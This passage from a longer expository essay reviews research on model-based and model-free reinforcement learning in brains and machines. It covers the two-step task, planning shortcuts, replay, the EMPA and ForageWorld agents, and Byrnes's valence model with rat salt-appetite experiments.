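value of A = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

value of B = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

She therefore chooses A. This time it leads to the blue screen, which is unusual, and she picks the better symbol there and wins. If she moves her estimate halfway towards each new outcome, the value of the blue screen rises from 0.3 to 0.65. This raises the value of A a little and the value of B much more, because B is the usual way to reach the blue screen.

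A model-free player draws a different lesson. He chose A and then won, so he raises the stored value of A and leaves B alone. If he started with the same values as the model-based player, the two now compare as follows:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players, before the win | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Model-based player, after the win | 0.755 | 0.695 | 0.06 |
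| Model-free player, after the win | 0.825 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

After a rare transition leads to a win, the model-free player becomes more likely to repeat his first choice, while the model-based player becomes less likely to repeat hers. One more win on the blue screen would make her prefer B.

Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 trials each. Winning generally made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. But the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which simple model-free learning can't explain. Fourteen of the 17 showed the effect of winning, ten showed the dependence on the transition, and seven showed both. The researchers then fitted a learner that takes a weighted average of model-free and model-based values. The median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

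In the players' brain scans, the prediction-error signal in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based values, and it was more model-based in people whose choices relied more on planning. This did not fit the idea of two separate systems, because a signal from a purely model-free learner should have ignored the 70/30 links, even in people whose choices took account of them. The expectations that go into the reward-prediction error may therefore come partly from planning, though scans like these don't measure dopamine directly.

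### Whether people really mix the two

The 61/39 split may be due more to the task instructions than to how the brain learns. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

They found this by accident. As they explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had designed their own version of the task to study habits, and found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that their participants must have misunderstood the task. Hoping to clear up the confusion, they borrowed an idea from a version for children and replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about physical causes and effects. They did not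 expect this to remove all the evidence of model-free learning as well. An earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), describes a version about magic carpets with 21 participants and one about spaceships with 24. Both stories gave a reason for the rare transitions.

A player who misunderstands the task could seem to be acting out of habit. Suppose she wrongly believes that the links between the symbols and the screens change over time. She chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. She infers that A now leads to blue, and chooses A again to get back there. She is planning with an inaccurate world model, but she makes the same choice as a model-free player would. Hare and Feher da Silva simulated purely model-based players with inaccurate models and found that the standard analysis could classify them as partly model-free. They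 also found evidence that many real participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

This is a serious objection to the original percentages, but it doesn't show that people lack a model-free system. A story could also make planning easier, so that fewer people need to rely on habit. People also had little reason to plan in the original task. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning in that task does not make choices more accurate, so a player who can plan may reasonably choose not to. The weights would then depend on the task and its rewards, and would not measure how much of the brain is model-based.

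Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of taking a sophisticated model-free strategy for planning. A player might treat recent wins on pink and recent wins on blue as two different situations. By trial and error, she could learn that A does well in the first and B in the second, without ever predicting where either symbol leads. After a win on the blue screen, she would switch to B, as a planner would. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* adds that changes to the task's design alter the choices expected from each strategy, so the same analysis can mean different things in different versions.

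Choices alone leave much room for interpretation, so recordings from individual neurons are valuable, though so far they come from other animals. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* (Miranda, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 661 neurons in two macaques playing a version of the two-step task. Planning did increase reward in this version, where a simulated model-based player earned 1.30 units per trial, compared with 1.24 for a model-free player and 1.00 for one that chose at random. A mixture of the two strategies best described the monkeys' choices, with the model-based part dominant.

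The clearest signs of planning were in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the prefrontal cortex. To use the 70/30 links, a monkey must combine three facts about the last trial: what it chose, whether the transition was common or rare, and how much reward it got. Neurons in the anterior cingulate encoded this combination while the monkey made its first choice on the next trial. About 30 per cent of them tracked the model-based value of an option but not the model-free value, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. Another 18 per cent tracked both. The region also responded to common transitions much as it did to high rewards, and to rare transitions much as it did to low rewards. The monkeys usually chose the option they expected to lead to a good outcome, so a rare transition made a high reward less likely.

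After a common transition, neurons in the caudate, part of the striatum, responded more positively to the value of the first option the monkey had chosen, but after a rare transition they responded more positively to the value of the one it had rejected, which would normally have led to the screen it was now facing. A system that only stored past successes would not be expected to produce this reversal. Neurons in both the caudate and the neighbouring putamen also fired more when the current reward was larger and less when the previous reward had been large. A prediction error should follow this pattern, because a large previous reward raises the expectation with which the current reward is compared.

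These results support the view that the two kinds of evaluation happen at once and in overlapping regions, but they don't establish that the monkeys planned. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the apparently model-based signals might be predictions about hidden situations that a model-free system then learns from, like the player who keeps track of which screen has been giving rewards. The monkeys had practised extensively before the recordings began, so they had time to develop such a strategy.

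### How people keep deeper planning affordable

The two-step task has only two first choices and two places to end up, so a player can consider every combination. This soon becomes impossible as sequences of choices get longer, and experiments suggest that people reduce the effort of planning in several ways.

One shortcut is *pruning*, or dropping a line of thought as soon as it looks bad. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which people moved through a network of states. They chose between two moves at each state, and every move won or lost them money. The best route sometimes began with a large loss that led to larger gains. People considered several possible sequences of moves but stopped following the unpromising ones. They also broke the problem into a hierarchy of smaller tasks.

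Pruning saves a lot of work. Eight two-way choices in a row give 2⁸, or 256, possible sequences, and rejecting one of the two opening moves removes 128 of them. But it can also discard the best route. If one route loses £50 and then gains £100, while another loses £5 and then gains £10, a planner who rejects the first route because of the £50 loss makes £5 instead of £50.

People can also save effort by planning fewer steps ahead. In another task that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, people traced a path through discs scrolling down a touchscreen and earned more for larger discs. They planned several steps ahead, but when this became too demanding, they preferred to plan fewer steps or revise their plan less often rather than calculate less precisely.

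According to one proposal, known as *plan-until-habit*, people search forward to a certain depth and then use stored values, learned from past experience, to estimate everything after that. If the driver facing thirty junctions looks only five ahead, she has 32 routes to consider instead of more than a billion, provided she has a rough sense of how good it is to be at the end of each one. She would search a branch further only if doing so could change her decision by enough to matter. Simulations of plan-until-habit reproduce people's shallower planning under time pressure and their gradual shift from planning to habit as they practise. If people plan this way, they combine model-based and model-free learning within a single decision, and the quality of a plan depends heavily on the stored values used where the search stops.

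A planner can also simplify the model. According to da Silva Castanheira (2025), people simplify a problem in a way that follows the natural shape of visual attention, which works like a spotlight on part of the scene. Information within one half of the visual field is more readily available for planning.

### Searching a board game

Van Opheusden and colleagues combined many of these shortcuts in a model of how people play Four-in-a-Row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. About 12 million billion positions are possible before a game ends, so nobody can search them all. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model chooses a move.

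It first scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three in a row with the fourth square empty, or two adjacent pieces with room to extend. Each type of pattern has a weight, pieces near the centre add a bonus, and the opponent's patterns lower the score. If a three is worth 4 points and a pair is worth 1, a player with one of each has a score of 5 − 2 = 3 against an opponent with two pairs. Patterns count for more if they belong to the player about to move.

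The model then searches in rounds. In each round, it takes the most promising position found so far, generates every legal move from it, and scores the results. It discards any move whose score falls too far below the best, then uses the new scores to revise the value of the earlier moves, assuming that each player will make their best move. After each round, the search has a fixed chance of stopping, and when it stops the model plays the best move it has found. If that chance is 1 per cent, the search lasts about 100 rounds on average. But the depth of the search grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in rounds lets the model look about the same number of moves further ahead.

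The model also allows for mistakes by sometimes overlooking a pattern on the board and occasionally playing at random. By fitting the model to a person's games, researchers can estimate how far ahead the person looks, how well they judge positions, and how often they overlook something.

Holton and colleagues used this method to investigate why damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, often disrupts everyday planning. They compared ten patients with damage there, eight with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people of similar age. Each played 40 games against computer opponents whose difficulty adjusted to the player's results.

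The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups. Their median rating was −66, against 33.5 for the patients with damage elsewhere and 27.5 for the healthy players. On the usual scale for such ratings, a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent would take about 64 per cent of the points in a match. Most clearly, the ventromedial patients overlooked more patterns than either comparison group. They also searched less deeply than the patients with damage elsewhere. Their search was shallower than that of the healthy players too, but not significantly so (p = 0.073). The difference in depth was significant when the researchers pooled the two comparison groups.

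The patients' judgement of positions was not significantly worse, but this is weak evidence that the damage affects looking ahead and leaves evaluation intact. The p-values for judgement were 0.072 and 0.078, about the same as for search depth in the comparison with healthy players, and with only ten patients the study could easily have missed a real difference. Three of the ten also had damage in the ventral striatum or another part of the prefrontal cortex.

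Holton and colleagues found a different result with the two-step task, which they gave to 30 patients with ventromedial damage, 19 with damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. None of the groups showed significant model-based planning in their choices, and the groups did not differ. Yet all three took longer to make their second choice after a rare transition. They had learned which screen to expect and were surprised to see the other one, but they did not use this knowledge when they next chose between A and B.

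So having a world model doesn't mean that a person will plan with it. Age may have played a part, since the participants were mostly in their fifties and sixties and earlier research had also found less model-based choice in older people. Lack of incentive may have contributed too, for the reason already given. All but one of the patients who played Four-in-a-Row had done the two-step task about two years earlier, and the patients showed clear signs of planning in the board game. Failing to plan two steps ahead in a gambling task therefore doesn't show that someone is unable to plan. Inferring a general ability to plan from a high score calls for the same caution.

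### Thinking ahead between decisions

People can do some of their planning outside the moment of choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues report evidence that the brain simulates possible events just after a reward arrives and during rest between trials. Much of this research concerns *replay*, in which the hippocampus (a structure essential for memory and navigation) shows the pattern of activity that belongs to another place or time. In rats, the replayed places can form a path, sometimes one the animal is about to take.

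Simple temporal-difference learning is slow on long sequences because value spreads back only one step per repetition. Replay could solve this problem by letting a learner go over the steps from memory instead of repeating them. If it starts at the reward and works backwards, it updates each step just after the one that follows it. With a learning rate of 1, a single backward pass would carry the full value of the reward to the first step. With lower rates, the learner would need several passes, but it could still learn from a single experience.

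The brain would have to choose carefully what to replay to get the most from it. Several theoretical studies propose that the brain favours the places whose reactivation is most useful for working out the values of decisions, and Kuperwajs and colleagues say this can explain which places the hippocampus reactivates. Replay also allows planning to improve habits, because a model-free system can learn from simulated experiences as well as real ones. Planning done when there is time can therefore make the right action come quickly later.

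Researchers have to look for replay in people with brain scans, including scans that detect the magnetic fields of active neurons. They have found rapid sequences in which the brain represents one state after another at intervals of 40 to 200 milliseconds. At that speed, a backward pass through a hundred steps would take 4 to 20 seconds. They have also found a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per state, which is probably closer to the conscious experience of thinking something through. This slower process occurs in the hippocampus and later moves to the prefrontal cortex. Nobody knows yet whether the fast and slow sequences have different functions. Much of the human evidence is a correlation between simulation in the brain and people's later decisions, so it is hard to say how much planning depends on replay.

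### World models as theories

In the two-step task, the world model is little more than a pair of probabilities, and in Four-in-a-Row someone explains the rules before the first game. In ordinary life, people often have to discover what kinds of things exist and how they affect one another. *Theory-based RL* proposes that people do this by forming causal theories, much as scientists do, and then plan with them.

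Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a program called EMPA on this principle and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. EMPA starts with general assumptions that a game contains objects of various kinds, that objects move and may have goals, and that something can happen when two of them touch. It must then learn which rules apply in each game. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules.

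EMPA narrows down the possible sets of rules with Bayes's rule, giving more weight to a set the better it explains what has happened so far. To learn more, it brings together objects that it has not yet seen touch. If it has never seen the player's character touch a key, it plans a route to the key to find out what happens. Once it has a plausible set of rules, it uses them to simulate the results of different moves. It scores moves higher if they reach a goal, complete a step towards one, or get closer to that step. For example, if a key opens the exit, it can aim for the key first, and a move towards the key scores higher than a move away from it.

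The researchers measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels that a player won by the number of levels won per move. On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was between one-tenth and ten times that of people. They also tested DDQN, a well-known model-free program that learns the values of actions with a neural network. People were more than 100 times as efficient as DDQN on 67 games and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, where the player must push boxes into holes to reach a key, people and EMPA typically completed all five levels within 1,000 moves. DDQN needed 250,000 moves to complete two levels and had not completed the rest after a million.

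The comparison with DDQN was not meant to be fair, as Tsividis and colleagues point out. DDQN starts with no knowledge, and after 1,000 moves it is still exploring at random. Removing parts of EMPA was more revealing. A version that explored at random failed badly in games that took several steps before it could discover how to win. A version without credit for intermediate steps could not complete even one level of some games. To play well, EMPA needed both a correct theory and a way to tell which imagined futures were worth pursuing.

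Unlike any scientist, EMPA also started with the true rules among its possible theories, because it describes theories in part of the language that the games' designers used to write the games. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of having to pick them out of an image. People might have a similar advantage in everyday physics, since even infants seem to divide the world into objects and agents. But part of Wiles's work was finding the right concepts to describe the problem.

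EMPA is a borderline case of RL in the sense used here. It learns from rewards which events are good, and this changes what it does. But it doesn't keep a record of how well each action has turned out, and its rules for giving itself credit stay fixed. In that respect it resembles a satnav that learns its own map. Its success suggests that a good enough causal theory can replace much trial and error, at least in games where someone else has defined winning.

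### Planning in networks that nobody designed to plan

EMPA has separate, built-in parts for exploring, modelling and planning. Planning might also arise in a system that has no such parts and learns only from reward. If so, model-free learning could produce something like a world model on its own.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for this in a simulated world called ForageWorld. The agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares and sees only a small area around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food occurs in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover, and when the agent dies it starts again in a world with a different layout. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its activity back into itself and so can carry information from one moment to the next. The researchers used a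 standard model-free method to train it to survive, and also trained it to track its position relative to its starting point, as many animals do.

Agents developed a consistent strategy in each new world. They first made exploratory loops, setting out in a different direction each time and returning to the start. Later they mostly travelled directly between food patches they had found, preferring recently visited patches that had provided plenty of food. The training did not reward exploration for its own sake. The strategy resembles what biologists have seen in foraging insects and rodents.

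To test whether the agents planned, the researchers tried to predict an agent's future position from the activity inside its network. They could do this accurately at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they interpret as a strong sign of planning. The result is suggestive, but an agent that heads steadily for a remembered patch has a predictable future position even if it decides each step as it comes. A better test would be a version of the closed bridge, in which researchers block the route to the patch, let the agent learn of this from a distance, and see whether it chooses another route before it reaches the obstacle.

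Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that earlier studies had found emergent planning in recurrent networks on simpler tasks that required it. If that interpretation is right, "model-free" describes how the designers trained the network, not what the network learned to compute. The same would apply to the brain. Dopamine could train the prefrontal cortex by a simple model-free rule, and the trained cortex could still predict the consequences of actions and choose between them.

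A related idea is that the division between habit and planning could itself develop through learning. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained a pair of recurrent networks with RL. One proposes an action and the other can overrule it. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the first network + departures of the second from the first)

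where λ sets how much simplicity matters. The first network therefore learns simple behaviour that usually works, and the second intervenes when the simple behaviour would go wrong.

The researchers then trained the pair of networks to navigate to whichever of two goals a signal indicated, one of which came up more often. The complete system could reach both. When they removed the second network, the remaining one ignored the signal and always went to the more common goal. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex make a similar mistake, often heading for a familiar place when they have set out for a new one. Both networks had the same design and learned from the same rewards, so finding habit-like and plan-like behaviour in the brain doesn't prove that evolution built a separate system for each.

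### From minutes to years

All these tasks are short compared with the work that needs explaining. In the original two-step task, players had two seconds to make each choice and found out immediately whether they had won. A game of Four-in-a-Row lasts at most 36 moves, and people learned most of the video games in a few minutes. The agents in ForageWorld can survive for thousands of steps, but their needs stay the same throughout.

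Planning a longer project takes more than a deeper search. At 800 milliseconds per imagined state, someone who spent eight hours a day thinking ahead would get through 36,000 states a day. Over Wiles's seven years, they would get through about 92 million, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the positions in Four-in-a-Row. Fast replay would multiply that total by 4 to 20, which would make very little difference.

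Breaking the work into a hierarchy would help much more. Someone who plans seven years as seven one-year steps, with five options at each step, has only 78,125 sequences to consider, and pruning would quickly reduce that number. But the options in such a plan are things like "learn more about modular forms" or "try to adapt Mazur's method". The planner has to come up with these options, and the world model can predict very little about where they lead, because the research is meant to find that out.

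Pruning is also riskier over such a long time. Wiles worked on the problem for years without a finished proof, and a planner who abandons any route that starts with a large loss would never have begun. To continue, he must have estimated that the work was promising enough to justify the time. People in the laboratory can base such estimates on hundreds of previous trials or on patterns that recur in every game, but Wiles had to make them for a proof that nobody had completed, using ideas that were partly his own.

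## How the brain may judge and reinforce ideas and plans

Byrnes thinks judgements like Wiles's, about which ideas deserve more work, come from the same system that makes a hungry rat approach food. In his model, the brain gives each thought a score for how good or bad it is, which he calls its *valence*. The score determines whether the thought stays in mind and, over time, affects which thoughts come up. Byrnes presents most of the details as his own current beliefs rather than a consensus among neuroscientists, and some parts of the model have much better support than others.

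### The model step by step

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a part that genes mostly wire in advance, the hypothalamus and brainstem. Inborn circuits for complicated behaviour certainly exist, since researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that set off aggression or parental care. But the clean division between the two parts is something of a simplification.

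Each cycle begins when the cortex produces a thought. Byrnes uses "thought" to mean everything the cortex is representing at that moment, including sights, memories, plans and imminent actions. The world model limits what the thought can be. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar, but she can't sincerely think that she is doing it. Many thoughts remain possible within those limits, and the cortex also selects among them, so it acts as both the world model and the actor.

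Next, a large set of learned predictors scores the thought. Byrnes places them mainly in the striatum and amygdala and guesses that there are hundreds or thousands. One might predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps, and another crying. A much larger one predicts valence. The predictors can use any concept active in the cortex as evidence, which is how some people can make themselves cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

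Any theory of this kind has to explain how inborn circuits can respond to learned concepts. Genes can wire up a response to sugar on the tongue, but not to "modular forms", because nobody is born with that concept and it may end up in different neurons in different people. The predictors solve this problem by turning every thought, however abstract, into the same fixed list of predictions, which inborn circuits can use. The dopamine experiments support the idea of a learned prediction of reward, but they don't show that the brain has such a list, so this part of the model remains a hypothesis.

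The hardwired circuits then combine the list with information about the body, such as pain and hunger, and produce the actual valence. They often use the learned guess unchanged and at other times override it, but Byrnes suspects they usually do something in between. For example, if the learned guess is +4, the hardwired circuits' own calculation is −6, and both have equal weight, the actual valence is −1.

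A thought with positive valence persists and grows stronger, and any action it includes is likely to happen. If the valence is negative, the thought disappears and the cortex finds another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a swimming bacterium, which keeps going while conditions improve and turns in a random direction when they get worse. Similarly, someone simplifying an equation might think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and try something else.

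Finally, both parts learn. Each predictor adjusts towards the signal it should have predicted. The cortex improves its world model by predicting sensory input, which requires no reward. It also learns to produce thoughts with higher valence, which is RL applied to thinking.

Valence differs from pleasure. In the introduction to his *Valence* series (2023), Byrnes gives the example of going upstairs for a sweater. The walk isn't enjoyable, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence because it includes being warm. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) independently supports this distinction by treating liking, wanting and learning as separable parts of reward. Valence is closest to wanting. Valence also belongs to a thought rather than an activity, so going to the gym may seem appealing when thought of as a way to keep a New Year's resolution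 and unappealing when thought of as an hour in a cold, smelly room.

### From the first bite to the bakery

Byrnes illustrates the model with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake he once ate and has wanted again ever since. Before the first bite, he might have believed the cake would be delicious, but his predictors had no experience of it. Suppose they gave the bite a valence of +2. The taste reached both his cortex and his brainstem. In the model, brainstem circuits responded with a valence of +10, along with salivation and other bodily reactions, and sent corrections to the predictors. With a learning rate of one half, the valence predictor would move from +2 to +6.

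The predictor's evidence included the concept "eating prinsesstårta", so this concept raises the valence of other thoughts that contain it. Two years later, an idle thought about the cake might have a valence of +1, a workable plan to get some +3, and the decision to phone a bakery +4. Each step towards the cake raises the valence, while drifting back to idle musing would lower it. Byrnes thinks that children learn this general pattern early, because vague thoughts of a thing often come just before plans to get it, and plans often come just before the thing itself. A new desire can then give value to all the steps without the person having to learn the value of each one separately.

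The other predictors can interfere. If he feels sick when he picks up the phone, the thought of ordering a large cake weakly predicts eating, and his brainstem responds badly, so ordering seems unappealing even though he knows he will feel fine next week. He may order it anyway if the learned valence is strong enough, or if he thinks of himself as someone who plans sensibly, because that thought is scored separately.

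Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of how the brain moves from musing to planning. One reader pointed out that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake should activate the concept of eating it far more than looking up the nearest cash machine would, although looking up the machine is more likely to lead to cake. If activation were all that mattered, pleasant daydreams would crowd out useful plans. Byrnes agreed that his earlier explanation was dubious. He now proposes that some signal in the cortex distinguishes fantasies from workable plans, since people can usually tell them apart, and that the predictors learn to use it. Daydreams would keep a little value because they sometimes turn into plans.

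The essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* reaches a similar answer by arguing that an animal would starve if it could reward itself fully just by imagining food. Its critic therefore has to learn the difference between imagining a good outcome and making a plan that should bring it about. This is plausible, because animals readily learn that a cue that normally predicts reward doesn't predict it when another cue is present. But nobody has shown that the brain keeps imagined rewards from replacing real ones this way, and people do sometimes daydream instead of working.

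A more radical objection is that people just copy behaviour that others have found useful, and don't plan towards distant goals at all. On this view, someone orders a cake a week ahead because he has learned that people do that, and school leavers apply to universities because it's the normal thing to do. Even a company founder is copying a familiar role. People who hold this view also ask how a brain could learn that ordering leads to cake when the cake arrives a week later.

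The last question is easy to answer, because a world model can include facts from conversation as well as from experience, just as the driver used the radio report about the bridge. People who understood the two-step task also chose according to the consequences of rules they had just learned, which custom could not have taught them. But those choices took seconds. Over months and years, culture probably supplies most of the options people consider, and the desire for approval may supply much of their motivation. Byrnes can accept both points, because his model includes inborn social drives. But his argument requires that people also judge an unfamiliar plan by the results they expect from it, and the evidence that they do this for long plans is mostly everyday experience.

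### Why thoughts take turns

Byrnes argues that people have to compare complete plans by considering them one at a time. The thought "I'll go to the café" involves activity across much of the cortex, and "I'll go to the gym" uses many of the same neurons in a different pattern, so the two patterns would interfere if both were active at once. He compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that can store many patterns but settles into only one at a time. Smaller possibilities can still compete simultaneously within part of the cortex before one wins.

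A person might think of the gym, then the café, and then the gym again if the café seems worse. Rats appear to do something similar. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from *place cells* in the hippocampus, which fire when a rat is in a particular location. While rats paused at a fork in a maze, the cells' activity briefly represented places ahead of them, first along one path and then along the other. This is good evidence that rats represent possible routes in sequence, but it doesn't show that the brain scores each route as it appears or that the score determines the choice.

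Taking turns also limits judgement to what comes to mind. A plan that never occurs to Wiles gets no score, however good it would have been. Over time, favourable scores could make similar thoughts more likely to occur to him, which might be part of what mathematicians mean by developing an intuition. *Valence & Normativity*, another part of Byrnes's series, points out that valence seems to belong to the things themselves. If thoughts about the moon have high valence, the moon itself seems cool. A method that has acquired high valence might likewise seem beautiful or promising in itself.

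### Reward that depends on thoughts

In a textbook RL problem, reward depends on the state of the world and the learner's action. In Byrnes's model, it also depends on what the learner is thinking. Two people sitting still in identical rooms could receive different rewards because one is imagining a triumph and the other a humiliation. The model would fit the textbook form if the current thought counted as part of the state and choosing a new thought counted as an action. But the learner would then have considerable control over the source of its own reward, which is why the daydream problem arises.

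Valence also combines the roles of reward and value function, which textbooks keep separate. It can act like a reward, as when pain directly produces negative valence, or like a value function, as when walking to the cupboard has positive valence because there are sweets inside. When the hardwired circuits accept the learned value estimate, that estimate becomes the signal that keeps or drops the thought.

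This could help with long projects. Byrnes imagines someone whose crush will date him only if he gets a proper job. Two months later, he is checking the spelling in a cover letter. His heart isn't racing, but the distant prospect still makes the task worth doing. If valence can carry over that many steps, the prospect of a proof could make it worth reading a paper this afternoon. The discounting in standard RL makes such long-range motivation hard to explain. However, the example works only if valence fades slowly enough, and it includes no measurement of how fast valence fades.

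Byrnes's model also distinguishes what would be rewarding from what a person wants. One reader of *Human preferences as RL critic values* objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, yet he doesn't prefer it. In the model, his preference depends on the valence of the thought of taking heroin now. For most people, that thought includes addiction and disgrace, and they never take the drug, so its actual reward never corrects their estimate.

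### Wanting something that has only been unpleasant

A brain is more useful for invention if it can value things it has never enjoyed. An experiment with very salty water provides striking evidence that animals can do this. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats that when one metal lever appeared with a sound, a tube would squirt a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into their mouths. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

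After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency. As far as the researchers knew, the rats had never been in this state before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

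A model-free learner can't do this, because its stored value for the lever was negative and nothing had happened to update it. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that ordinary model-based planning doesn't quite explain it either. A planner could predict that the lever means salt, but its stored value for intense saltiness would reflect only disgust. The rats must somehow have combined their knowledge of what the lever predicted with an inborn response to needing salt.

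*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) provides an equation for such a reversal:

current value of the cue = remembered reward + log κ + γ × value of what follows

where κ reflects the animal's bodily state and γ is the discount rate. In the normal state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so a remembered reward of −3 stays at −3 if nothing else follows. If salt deficiency raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm adds 4.6 and the value becomes +1.6. But κ has to apply to salt alone, or the sugar lever would also have become more attractive. The equation therefore describes the reversal without explaining how the brain knows which cue to change. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes a related approach and adds to an RL model a term for how far the body is from its proper balance.

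In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes suggests that the rats' predictors signalled that salt was coming both before and after the injections, but that hardwired circuits responded with disgust before and strong approval after, because the rats' bodily state had changed. These circuits also overrode the learned guess that the lever was bad.

Dopamine's role is less clear. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that when salt-deficient animals saw the salt lever, the midbrain region containing dopamine neurons had much more of a protein that marks recent neural activity. The deficiency alone did not have this effect, according to Dayan and Berridge. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* also reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt according to the animal's sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part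 of the ventral striatum, did not change the animals' salt appetite. The change in the dopamine signal may therefore accompany the new desire without being necessary for it, at least in that region.

### How far inborn wants reach

Rats often fail a very similar test. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. But other rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. The first rats apparently didn't realise that sugar water would be especially good when they were thirsty.

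Byrnes thinks timing explains much of the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever withdrew after eight seconds and the salt arrived immediately, whereas rats in the other experiment had to press a lever, walk to a food dispenser and open a flap. When those rats were trained hungry and tested full, they kept pressing the lever but often didn't open the flap. Byrnes imagines them setting off towards the food, realising when they got close that they weren't hungry, and later pressing the lever again.

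Something similar happened to Dickinson himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Byrnes concludes that predictions of specific bodily events, such as nausea or the taste of salt, fade when the event is more than seconds away, while predictions of valence extend much further ahead. Byrnes has since added that this is too simple for humans, because after that morning just the idea of watermelon would probably have made Dickinson nauseous.

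Another possible explanation is that salt and sugar water depend on different inborn circuits. Byrnes also suggests that the salt rats could have generalised from earlier experience, since their ordinary food was probably a little salty and they may sometimes have been slightly short of salt. He thinks this is less likely, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

Either way, the experiment provides limited support for Byrnes's account of ideas. It shows that an animal can want something it has only ever found disgusting. But the rats wanted salt because of an inborn appetite, and mathematicians have no such appetite for modular forms. If predictions of bodily events fade as quickly as Byrnes thinks, a mathematician's long-term judgement must depend mainly on learned valence. The experiment reveals little about that kind of judgement, because the rats' learned valence for salt was wrong.

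### Inferred values, new foods and creative ideas

Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) tested whether dopamine neurons respond to value that an animal has only inferred. Rats first learned, without any reward, that one neutral cue came before another. The second cue was then presented without the first and followed by reward. When the first cue returned, dopamine neurons responded to it, although reward had never followed it. They responded less to a control cue whose partner had not predicted reward.

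The rats may have worked out at the final test that the first cue would lead to the second and then to reward. Or they may have thought of the first cue while getting the reward, so that the thought gained value at that point. Each explanation supports part of Byrnes's model. The first implies that the brain can value a predicted event before experiencing it, and the second implies that reward can reinforce a thought about something absent.

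People can also judge combinations they have never tried. Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013) asked volunteers to value unfamiliar foods made from familiar ingredients, such as tea-flavoured jelly. Brain regions respond less when the same neurons have just been active, and the researchers used this effect to look for memories of the individual ingredients. The results suggested that people recalled both ingredients at once, in the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex, and used these memories to construct a value for the combination.

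The tea and jelly experiment is a better model of invention than the salt experiment, since many new ideas combine old ones. Wiles, for example, combined methods that other mathematicians had developed for different purposes. But people already know roughly what tea and jelly are like, and can check their judgement of the mixture in seconds. A mathematician may need a year to find out that two good methods are useless together.

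The most direct evidence about ideas comes from work by Alizée Lopez-Persem, Emmanuelle Volle and colleagues. Participants responded to words with either the first association that came to mind or a more creative one. They also rated how much they liked each association, how original it was, and how well it fitted. How much people liked an association depended on both its originality and its fit, in proportions that varied from person to person, and they were quicker to produce associations they liked. In brain scans, activity in regions that respond to rewards such as food and money also varied with how much people liked their ideas.

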